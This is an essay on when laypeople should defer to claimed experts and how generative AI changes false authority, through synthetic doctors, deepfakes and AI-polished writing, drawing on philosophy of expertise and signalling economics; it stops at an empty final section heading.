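# Deference to claimed experts and the effect of generative AI on false authority

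## What it means to defer to a claimed expert

Epistemic deference means believing something because an expert says so, without judging the reasons oneself. Patients defer to doctors this way, and physicists defer to other physicists. Most people cannot test an expert's knowledge directly, so they rely on outward signs of it, such as a title, technical language or an assured manner. Impostors have long copied these signs. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, voices and video on request, can now copy most of them too, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

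A Facebook profile under the name Dr Alejandro Gómez posted a video claiming that four fruits starve cancer cells and inviting viewers to comment "NATURAL" if they wanted an ebook. The video drew more than 19,000 views. Many viewers commented the word, and one wrote, "Thank you for your advice, doctor." According to *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking outlet Maldita.es, there is no evidence that this doctor exists or that any fruit can starve a cancer. Google's Gemini detected in the video a watermark that Google's AI tools leave behind. Similar profiles show characters in white coats and send viewers to sites that sell supplements. Someone who comes across such a video must decide whether to believe it, with no medical training and perhaps a minute to spare.

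*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to apply them to new questions in it. An expert must have a substantial stock of true beliefs, so being slightly less wrong than everybody else is not enough. Goldman distinguishes expertise from reputation, since a person can be widely believed to be an expert without being one. The broader category of claimed experts includes anyone or anything presented as an expert, whether or not the claim is true. Goldman traces the difficulty of identifying real experts to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

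*Deference to Experts*, an encyclopedia entry by Worsnip, describes a trade-off that any definition of "expert" faces. If experts are the people publicly recognized as experts, they are easy to find, but some of them will be misinformed, biased or lying. If an expert is someone who is reliably right, then experts deserve belief, but laypeople can't check their record without some independent knowledge of the answers, which they lack. Goldman's definition concerns reliability, so a viewer can't tell whether someone meets it just by watching them on a screen.

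A credibility cue is a visible sign from which people infer expertise or honesty. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, list dozens that affect how people judge websites, including the author's credentials, citations to scientific work, clear professional writing and an attractive page. They treat credibility as the receiver's perception, so the same page can be credible to one reader and not to another. A credibility heuristic is a quick rule for basing trust on a cue. *Virtual lab coats*, a paper on verified credentials in social media posts, describes one such rule, *reputation*, by which readers extend the general standing of doctors to a doctor they have never heard of. Metzger and Flanagin point to growing evidence that such rules can work as well as more laborious checking. The reputation rule works well as long as most people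 who call themselves doctors are doctors.

### Why deference is usually reasonable

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that looking into matters personally, as a general policy, would make people's beliefs worse. He began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular kind. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

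Suppose person A has good reasons to believe a proposition, *p*. Person B does not, and may be unable even to follow A's reasons, but B has good reasons to believe *that A has good reasons*. Hardwig argues that B is then justified in believing *p*. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more. Someone who insisted on independent judgment about everything would end up with crude and untested opinions. Experts also rely on other people's reasons. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced.

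Hardwig said that B has no evidence for *p* itself, only evidence about A. Worsnip reports that recent work has dropped this restriction, because a reliable person's word is itself evidence for *p*. Philosophers still disagree about how much weight that word should get. Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski, among others, hold that laypeople should set their own judgment aside entirely where there are identifiable experts. Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves laypeople no defence when an expert says something absurd. Worsnip thinks her objection has more force against deferring to a single expert than to a broad consensus. A lone doctor in a Facebook video is at most a single expert, so the objection has more force there.

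For the viewer of the fruit video, though, the weak point comes earlier, in B's reasons for thinking that A knows anything. Hardwig conceded that a layperson with the right questions will catch only the more obvious quacks, and that careful people will sometimes fall for "phony or mistaken claims to expertise." He also allowed laypeople to refuse deference to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the outcome, which gives the viewer some grounds to refuse a doctor with something to sell. Still, it follows from his account that a person can reason well and end up believing an impostor. Being deceived therefore doesn't prove that a viewer is gullible, though a profile name and a video may not be good reasons to believe someone.

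### Two mistakes, and how to count them

Viewers can go wrong by believing a false expert or disbelieving a real one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three people each watch 20 videos. In ten, real doctors give true advice, and in the other ten, fake doctors give false advice. This example leaves out that real doctors are sometimes wrong and fake ones can say something true.

| Viewer | False doctors believed (of 10) | Real doctors believed (of 10) | Mistakes (of 20) | Discernment | True share of what the viewer believed |
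| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 2 of 3 (67%) |

If a researcher showed them only the false doctors, Ana and Ben would score the same and Chloe would score far better than both. But only Ana is much good at telling real doctors from false ones. Ben does about as well as chance, and Chloe avoids the fakes mainly by believing almost nobody. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) criticizes studies in which people rate only false items, because this design cannot separate a particular susceptibility to falsehoods from a readiness to believe things in general. The paper recommends measuring discernment, which is the average belief in true items minus the average belief in false ones,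 and then looking at the two averages separately.

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng make the same distinction in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, using methods from the study of perception. Let *H* be the share of true items a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity to truth is then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which is about 1.5 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 0.4 for Chloe. The threshold for accepting a claim is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is about −0.5 for Ana and 1.1 for Chloe. A higher *c* means the person is more reluctant to accept claims, whether true or false. People also tend to lower the threshold for claims that fit what they already think. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games designed to inoculate players against misinformation, which found that players accepted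 fewer falsehoods because they had become more reluctant to accept anything, not because they had become better at telling true from false.

How reluctant people should be to defer depends on how common fake experts are. In a feed of 100 videos, 90 of them from real doctors, Ana would make 13 mistakes at the rates in the table and Chloe would make 73. If 90 of the 100 were fakes, Ana would make 37 and Chloe only 17. So if false experts became much more common, blanket suspicion could be sensible even if nobody's ability to spot them had changed. These totals treat trusting a fake and dismissing a real doctor as equally bad, but giving up chemotherapy for fruit on a fake's advice is much worse than ignoring a real doctor's sound advice about sleep.

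Calibration is the match between confidence, or trust, and actual accuracy. The last column shows the confidence it requires. Ana was right about 69% of the videos she believed, so she was well calibrated if she felt roughly 70% sure of each, and overconfident if she felt 95% sure. Chloe's discernment is far lower than Ana's, but her beliefs would warrant almost the same confidence, so a person can be well calibrated and still have poor discernment.

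Studies that measure both belief in false claims and doubt about true ones have not found people to be wholly gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. People rated the true items as more accurate than the false ones by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, a lean towards scepticism of 0.32 standard deviations. The items were mostly headlines, not videos of a doctor talking to the camera. Asking people about accuracy also puts them on their guard. In a study of political information that Gawronski and colleagues describe, participants separated true from false quite well when judging accuracy, but no better than chance when deciding what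 to share.

Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, reviewed 25 studies of health claims on social media and found people only marginally more persuaded by experts than by nonexperts. This suggests that people do not automatically defer to experts. The review cannot show whether participants should have trusted the experts more, because it compared kinds of source and did not select studies by whether the claims were true. A patient who has lived with a disease may also know useful things that a physician does not.

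### Where generative AI comes in

Dr Gómez is a synthetic expert, an imaginary person whose words, image, voice or video are generated by AI. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a paper that proposes a framework for the subject, describes how a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes a clinical-sounding script, which is then performed in a synthetic video.

Generative AI can also impersonate a real expert, in a deepfake that shows them saying something they never said. CNN's Sanjay Gupta told the network that deepfakes of him promoting products such as an Alzheimer's "cure" had fooled even some of his acquaintances, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026). *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, makes the point that the false claim borrows authority a clinician already has. A search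 of a medical register should expose an invented doctor, but a search for Gupta turns up a real one, so the viewer still has to find out whether he made the video.

A less dramatic use of generative AI is to make a non-expert's writing sound expert. The author is a real person who signs their own name and may claim no title. Only the fluent prose, terminology and references suggest training the author lacks. Good writing was once, to some degree, a costly signal, a sign that is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to produce.

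Finally, people consult the AI itself as the expert. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, describes this as epistemic trust, a willingness to treat a source as a legitimate knower whose claims can guide belief and action. Both mistakes are possible here too. A system that has a large stock of truths in a subject and can apply them to new questions meets Goldman's criteria for an expert, and a person who ignores it may be missing good advice.

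These uses differ in whether anyone is lying. *Understanding interpretations of credibility, health literacy and health information seeking* restates an old distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is whether the speaker is a source of valid assertions, and trustworthiness is whether the speaker means to pass on the assertions they think most valid. A sincere doctor with outdated knowledge lacks expertise, while a knowledgeable doctor who takes money to praise a useless pill lacks trustworthiness.

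With AI, the lie can also be about who is speaking. Someone who runs a fake doctor's account deceives people about the speaker's identity, but may believe all of the account's medical claims. The American Medical Association (AMA) addresses this kind of deceit in its policy framework on deepfakes. The framework would prohibit using a physician's identity without consent in AI-generated content that falsely conveys the physician's endorsement, authorship or judgment and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient. A video could break this rule even if its medical claim were true. Laws against fraud do little when nobody means to deceive, which may be the case when a man asks a chatbot to write up his mistaken theory of diabetes, or when a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

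### Three questions for the evidence

Whether generative AI has made false authority a bigger problem depends on three questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

Counts of accounts and videos, along with prices, help show whether false expertise is cheaper to make, which is a question about supply. The fruit video's 19,000 views are also evidence of exposure, but they don't show how many viewers believed it. The grateful comment shows at most that one person wrote as if convinced.

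How hard a fake is to check depends on the checker's tools as well as on the quality of the fake. Finding the watermark in Dr Gómez's video required an AI system, and the watermark doesn't help a viewer who never thinks to ask for such a check.

To find out whether AI leads more people to believe false things, researchers need to know what the same people would have believed without it. Someone who accepts the fruit cure from a synthetic doctor might have accepted it last year from a human quack, in which case the AI has not added a false belief. The count also has to include people who stop believing real doctors. Think Global Health, an online publication, warns that patients who meet synthetic doctors start to doubt genuine medical messages too, but it offers this as a concern and gives no measurement. Guay and colleagues point out that disbelieving a truth often amounts to believing a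 falsehood. A person who rejects the evidence that a vaccine works, for example, may well believe that it does not. A false belief also does not always lead to harm, since a patient can believe in the four fruits and still have chemotherapy.

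## How a layperson could tell a real expert from a false one

Suppose a woman with cancer hears an oncologist recommend chemotherapy, then watches Dr Gómez recommend fruit. She has to choose between them without becoming an oncologist herself. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A scientist judging a colleague can start from her own views on the subject, but a novice has no such views, or none she trusts enough to use. Goldman thinks a novice can still find good reasons to believe one claimed expert over another, and he lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of them (which includes their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that each of these fails in the disputes where a novice most needs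 it.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Most of what an oncologist says in defence of chemotherapy is esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a novice can't check for herself. But if one side of a debate answers every objection and the other never does, she has some reason to think the first side knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Levy doubts that novices can tell a side that answers objections from one that is only quick and polished. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

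Answering every objection used to take some knowledge of the subject, or at least a lot of preparation. A language model can now write a rebuttal to any objection in seconds, in the right vocabulary, so someone running a fake doctor's account can answer every sceptical comment. They can also script both sides of a debate so that the fake doctor wins.

Credentials let a novice rely on the judgement of people who know the field. Goldman says an authority certifies trainees once they have shown that they know the field's methods and basic facts. A novice can recognise a degree without understanding what it took to earn, but degrees don't help her choose when both sides have them. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a past president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of climate change sceptics, and Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology and whose credentials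 opponents of Covid vaccines like to cite. Generative AI can fake a diploma, a CV and a website for an institute that doesn't exist, but it can't enter a name in a medical register.

A speaker's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the analyses sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so the gap doesn't prove that sponsorship biased the conclusions. Still, a favourable report is weak evidence if its source almost never writes an unfavourable one. Levy points out that climate sceptics also accuse climate scientists of having distorting interests, since the scientists need grants and care about prestige, and that judging whose incentives distort more takes expertise. A novice may find no conflict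 of interest for a synthetic doctor simply because the doctor has no past to look into, so the offer of an ebook is a better clue to a financial motive.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only someone who knows astronomy can say now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. A novice can also check a repair by seeing whether the car runs again. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people whom those experts train and vouch for.

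Levy replies that even a mechanic's record shows less than it seems to. If the new brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Patients have a harder time judging, because someone who has chemotherapy, eats the four fruits and recovers can't tell from her own case which of them helped. Levy adds that when a record is clear enough for anyone to judge, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

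Generative AI can write testimonials from patients who never existed. It also makes it easier to fake a track record from real predictions. Someone could set up 1,024 synthetic experts, give each a different combination of ten yes-or-no forecasts, and delete each account when it gets one wrong. One account would be left with a perfect score. Questions with many possible answers give some protection because, as Goldman notes, lucky guesses are much less likely. With a hundred possible answers to each question, it would take 10,000 accounts to guarantee just two correct answers in a row. A record that a hospital or regulator keeps, and that the claimed expert can't edit, is even harder to fake.

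### When a second voice adds nothing

Agreement among experts, one of the five signs, is harder to use than it looks, because a novice needs to know whether the experts judged the claim independently as well as how many agree. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If the novice starts with even odds, this expert's endorsement should raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If three such experts endorse the claim after each looked into it separately, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

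Goldman proves this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *H* be the claim, *X* the first expert and *Y* the second. The weight of hearing both endorse *H* is

When two people, *X* and *Y*, both endorse a claim *H*, the strength of the evidence their agreement gives for *H* is [P(*X* endorses *H* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* endorses *H* | not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* endorses *H* | *X* does, and *H*) ÷ P(*Y* endorses *H* | *X* does, and not-*H*)]. The first ratio compares how likely *X* is to endorse the claim if it is true with how likely *X* is to endorse it if it is false. The second makes the same comparison for *Y*, given that *X* has endorsed the claim. If *Y* would endorse whatever *X* endorses, the second ratio is 1, and *Y*'s agreement adds no evidence.

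The first bracket is 4 in this example. *Y* adds nothing when the second bracket equals 1, which happens when *Y* is just as likely to follow *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Someone who repeats only 40% of what *X* says, picked without regard to its truth, still adds nothing. If *Y* copies *X* half the time and otherwise judges alone, *Y* adds something, but less than an independent expert would. The second bracket is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the two together give 6 to 1, where two independent experts would give 16 to 1.

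A novice who mistakes three copies for three independent experts will expect to be wrong one time in 65 but will be wrong one time in five. She can also choose the less likely answer, because two experts who independently reject the claim outweigh any number of copies of one who accepts it, by 16 to 4. Goldman makes a similar point about creationists, who wouldn't deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists even if there were more of them.

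Generative AI makes it easy to produce copies of one opinion that look independent. One person can run fifty fake doctors from one script, and together they count as at most one opinion. Fifty sincere people who each post the same chatbot's answer to the same question may not count for much more. A novice can't easily tell how independent real experts are, either. Levy observes that scientists constantly rely on each other, and that judging how much reliance is too much takes knowledge of the field. Dissenters exploit this difficulty by calling a consensus groupthink.

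Some philosophers think Goldman discounts followers too heavily. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind the discount is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can add evidence if she is good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose three-quarters of claimed experts are right nine times in ten and the rest only guess. A claimed expert picked at random is then right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If a follower who can't judge the claim herself repeats only the sound experts, her agreement raises the odds to 9 to 1. Goldman's formula allows for this, since she is more likely to repeat a claim if it is true. But the example shows that a novice can't dismiss an opinion just because its holder got it from somebody else.

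Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection. An expert who takes a result from a colleague normally monitors that colleague's reliability and would drop the result if something looked wrong, so she adds a check even though she depends on the colleague. A follower who would repeat anything hardly counts as an expert. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a test that handles both kinds of follower. If someone could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their beliefs alone. By this test, fifty accounts with one script count as a single source, but a careful follower can add evidence because she might have picked somebody else to follow.

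### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A layperson who has chosen an expert still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. Zagzebski says she should replace them with the expert's belief, because the expert has probably already considered them and adding them again would count them twice. Lackey sees experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence that a layperson should weigh along with everything else she knows.

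The two views often lead to the same choice. Suppose the patient, judging alone, gets yes-or-no medical questions right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and she disagrees with an expert whose opinion alone would justify odds of 4 to 1. On Lackey's view she weighs the expert's opinion against her own reasons. If those reasons are independent of the expert's, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in the expert's favour, so she follows the expert and is 73% sure. On Zagzebski's view she also follows the expert, but is 80% sure. The choice changes only when she has, or thinks she has, very strong reasons of her own. If her reasons favour her own answer by 99 to 1, she should reject the advice on Lackey's view. Weighing therefore lets her reject absurd advice, as Lackey wants, but it also lets a man with a confident but mistaken theory of diabetes overrule his doctor.

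Impostors make replacement riskier. Zagzebski's rule covers only people whom the layperson has good reason to regard as authorities, so it doesn't cover a fake doctor. But a patient who mistakes Dr Gómez for an authority will set aside knowledge that might have warned her, such as the fact that people who eat plenty of fruit still get cancer. When a layperson is still deciding whether someone is an expert, weighing seems clearly better, because the plausibility of what a speaker says is part of the evidence about the speaker.

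### Can the public do this?

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and a web connection can judge scientific experts well enough. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to researchers who lead the field in question. She also lists signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest and cherry-picked data, and signs of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review. Laypeople can spot one of these signs, failing to respond to counterevidence, without technical knowledge. For example, a critic of evolution might say there are no transitional fossils, then just repeat the claim after a palaeontologist lists seven stages in the evolution of whales. Anderson tells laypeople to look for a consensus among trustworthy experts, and to suspend judgement until there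 is one.

Anderson tested this on global warming, using only the first few results of a Google search and prominent links from them. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. She also found the Oregon Petition, a statement against the consensus with a claimed 31,072 signatures. Only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 who claimed one in climate science, it found one active researcher. The petition's organizers had circulated it with a report formatted to look like an article from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a fake volume number. People were faking the look of expertise long before generative AI, and Anderson could find out about this fake because others had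 already exposed it.

Anderson's method resembles lateral reading, in which people check a source by seeing what others say about it. Her demonstration is limited because thousands of people had already argued about global warming in public, which left a record she could search. A supplement that went on sale last week won't have that kind of record. Anderson is also a philosopher who knew what to look for, and she didn't test whether ordinary people could do the same. Even so, a Reuters Institute (2026) paper includes her criteria in its guidance for journalists on choosing experts.

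Anderson concedes that many people who could make these judgements don't. In 2010, 48% of Americans told Gallup that claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated. She blames misleading news coverage, people's values, and their tendency to live among those who agree with them. In an experiment she cites, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants highly credentialed authors and varied their statements about climate risk. When an author called the risk high, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he called it low, the figures were 51% and 86%. The credentials were equally strong in both cases, so participants were judging the expert partly by whether they liked his conclusion.

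By contrast, Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that in some fields only experts can recognize experts. In what he calls obvious fields, outsiders can see whether the work succeeds. They can trust aeronautical engineers, for example, because planes rarely crash. In subtle fields they can't, and Nguyen admits that he couldn't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field through an obvious one that relies on it. They can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, so they have a reason to trust particle physicists too. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, and his likeliest examples are morality and art.

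Nguyen thinks that even there, someone with fairly good judgement can recognize a friend who sees the same things faster or explains them better, and can learn from that friend. But someone whose judgement is badly off will choose advisers with the same fault, and they will confirm each other's mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can start without anyone being lazy or malicious.

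Anderson and Nguyen may both be right, about different subjects. Nguyen places medicine among the fields where outsiders can run some tests, so Dr Gómez should be easier to expose than a fake spiritual adviser. But the person who needs these tests can't always run them. Someone who sees one man in a white coat in a video can't compare large groups of patients, as medical researchers can.

### Experts outside their field

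A real expert can also mislead people by speaking outside their field. Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when a person competent in one field passes judgement on a question in another where they lack competence. For example, a specialist in the evolution of viruses may not be competent to say whether a lockdown's benefits exceed its costs. Ballantyne allows that skills sometimes carry over between fields. Trespassers are hard for a novice to spot because their credentials are real, and generative AI can now also supply the other field's vocabulary, whose absence might otherwise have exposed them.

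The boundaries between fields aren't always clear. The philosopher Johnny Brennan classes William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate, as a trespasser. Levy points out that climate science draws heavily on physics, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't settle whether he is one. Levy also argues that if experts are unreliable when they judge disputes outside their field, laypeople who try to settle such disputes using Goldman's criteria are at least as unreliable. Watson, in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public lacks the means to judge between disagreeing experts.

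Levy's argument may be too broad. A layperson can expose an invented doctor by looking up whether the doctor has a licence, which doesn't require judging a dispute in oncology. The argument applies best to the cases Levy has in mind, sophisticated dissenters with real degrees.

### Vigilant people or a polluted environment

Levy thinks novices use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts the people it gives degrees to, and someone who trusts a television channel trusts a guest captioned as a professor. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both do this, and Levy thinks both respond rationally to the few cues they get. In his 2021 book *Bad Beliefs*, he argues that false beliefs often come from reasonable deference in a polluted environment, where people with something to sell or a cause to promote have planted misleading cues.

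Dan Sperber and colleagues were more optimistic in 2010. They argued that humans have developed ways of checking what they hear, because people couldn't have gone on benefiting from communication if speakers could easily exploit them. This "epistemic vigilance" includes attending to whether a speaker seems competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most observers assume, and that they err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

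Levy also accepts that people are vigilant, but he denies that vigilance can rescue someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources. The two accounts differ more over what should happen if credibility cues become easy to fake. On Mercier's view, people who learn that anyone can appear in a white coat should stop giving the coat much weight and fall back on sources they know and on what already seems plausible to them. Fake doctors would not gain much for long, and much of the harm would fall on unknown real doctors, especially those with something surprising to say. But this adjustment depends on people finding out that they were fooled, and a viewer who believed the fruit video and was never corrected would not have learned to give white coats less weight.

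Levy's view implies that false beliefs would become more common without anyone reasoning worse. The increase would be greatest among people whose usual sources pass along fake experts, while those whose sources check their guests would stay fairly safe. Teaching the public to look for credentials would do little, because most people already respond to them. Experiments on gullibility can show how well people use cues to expertise today, but testing these predictions requires following people as those cues become less reliable.

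Levy would focus on improving the cues themselves. He compares the situation to the growth of trade between strangers. Buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules. He wants similar institutions for knowledge that would make real experts more visible than charlatans, though he concedes that whoever ran them would be tempted to abuse their power.

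## What happens when expert-sounding writing becomes cheap

Laypeople recognise experts partly by their fluent, technical writing, and since late 2022 almost anyone has been able to produce such writing. Economists have studied how this affected readers who relied on writing to judge people, mostly employers reading job applications and reviewers reading scientific papers. These readers have much the same problem as a patient watching a doctor online.

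### Why a signal works

The standard account of costly signals is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In its model, employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers 1, and education teaches nothing useful. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1, in money and effort, and an able worker ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

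Reaching the level of education that employers require, *y*, raises any worker's pay by 1. It costs less able workers *y*, so they won't bother if *y* is above 1. It costs able workers *y*/2, so they will bother as long as *y* is below 2. If employers set *y* between 1 and 2, only able workers reach it, and employers are right to think that educated workers are better, even though the education taught them nothing.

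The signal depends on the difference in costs. If a new technology cut the less able worker's cost to ½, matching the abler worker's, both would clear any bar below 2 and neither would clear a higher one, so employers could learn nothing from education. But if the technology halved everyone's costs, education would still distinguish the two kinds of worker, with the bar now somewhere between 2 and 4. A signal can therefore become cheaper and remain useful, as long as it is still harder to acquire for people who lack the quality.

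Losing a signal isn't always bad for society. If half the workers are able and employers can't tell which ones, everyone earns 1.5. If employers set an education bar of 1.5, able workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25, so even they would be better off if nobody could signal. Autor points out in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* that, in Spence's model, the information may be worth less than it costs to reveal. That is easier to accept in hiring than in medicine, where choosing the wrong person can kill a patient.

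### Three ways the odds can change

AI can make good writing stronger or weaker evidence of expertise. The table shows three invented cases. In the first two, "passing" means writing well. In each case, by Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who passes is an expert equals the number of experts who pass divided by the number of people who pass.

| Case | Experts who pass | Non-experts who pass | Chance that someone who passes is an expert |
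| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI mainly helps non-experts: before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| after | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53% |
| AI mainly helps experts held back by language: before | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 67% |
| after | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% |
| Impostors multiply: before | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 99% |
| after | 81 of 90 | 100 of 1,000 | 45% |

When AI mainly helps non-experts, a reader who trusts good writing as much as before will be 80% sure that the writer is an expert, when the actual probability is 53%. Readers who lower their confidence to 53% will be well calibrated, but they will learn almost nothing about a writer's expertise from good writing, since half of all the writers are experts anyway.

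When AI mainly helps experts whose language held them back, good writing becomes stronger evidence of expertise, and bad writing becomes stronger evidence against it. Before AI, 60 of the 140 poor writers (43%) were experts. Afterwards, only 10 of 80 (about 13%) are, so readers have more reason to doubt an expert who writes badly and prefers not to use a chatbot.

When there are a hundred times as many impostors, but they are no more convincing, the check still passes 90% of experts and 10% of impostors. For 99% of those who pass to be experts again, it would have to pass one impostor in a thousand instead of one in ten. So evidence that people still spot the same share of fakes wouldn't show that they are just as safe.

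### An experiment with cover letters and start-up pitches

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested which of the first two cases is closer to the truth. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

*s* = *a* + *e*ₙ + *G* × *e*ₐ + *ε*,

where *a* is the sender's effort, *e*ₙ is expertise, *e*ₐ is the boost this sender gets from AI, and *ε* is luck. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. Readers know whether AI is available, but not how much it helped a particular sender. If it helped everyone equally, they could subtract the boost and lose nothing. Because it doesn't, a strong pitch could come from an expert or from somebody who is good with chatbots.

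The covariance between expertise and the boost from AI matters most. It is positive if experts gain more from AI than non-experts do. A boost unrelated to expertise only adds noise, and readers benefit only if experts gain a good deal more than non-experts. With the values Cowgill and colleagues use for an illustration (a variance of 1 for expertise and for luck, and 2 for the boost), the correlation between expertise and boost has to be above about 0.44. In principle, readers could also learn from the opposite pattern, because they would come to distrust brilliant pitches if AI made only non-experts' pitches brilliant.

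The experiments took place in 2023, with 343 senders and 801 readers recruited online. Some senders wrote cover letters for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others pitched start-ups in retail and education. Each sender had experience in only one of the two fields but had to sound like an expert in both. They first wrote each pitch without help, then could use ChatGPT to rewrite or improve it. Readers with hiring or investing experience in the field each judged eight pitches, knowing which ones the senders had used ChatGPT for. They estimated the chance that the sender had worked in the field, rated the pitch, and said what they would pay for further evidence, such as a background check.

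ChatGPT raised the language of the average pitch from about a high-school senior's level to a college senior's. Readers' ratings rose only from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. On average, readers thought a sender had a 45% chance of being an expert whether or not ChatGPT had helped. But when it had, they had more trouble telling which senders were experts, and they offered about $2 more per pitch for further evidence.

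Cowgill and colleagues put the loss of screening accuracy at 4% to 9%. The lower figure is the rise in readers' uncertainty, and the higher one is the rise in the squared gap between their estimates and the truth, both on a logarithmic scale. Without the logarithms, the average squared gap went from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from zero. With or without ChatGPT, the readers did worse than someone who answered "50%" every time, who would have scored 0.25. Across all the pitches, they gave real experts an average chance of about 47% of being experts and non-experts about 43%, so AI weakened a cue that was already of little use to them.

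The average also combines two opposite effects. Among senders from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and readers' squared errors rose by roughly 19%. Among senders from countries such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it helped experts more, and errors fell by roughly 16%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in education for years knows the English names of its software even if their general English is poor, so they can steer the chatbot better than a novice. This improvement was less clear when the researchers measured readers' uncertainty instead of their errors. Still, the result is evidence that AI can help readers recognise some experts they would otherwise have overlooked.

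In everyday life, nobody tells readers which texts a chatbot helped to write. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. Those answers also scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. The examiners were marking as usual rather than looking for AI, which is closer to how most people read.

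### What employers did on Freelancer.com

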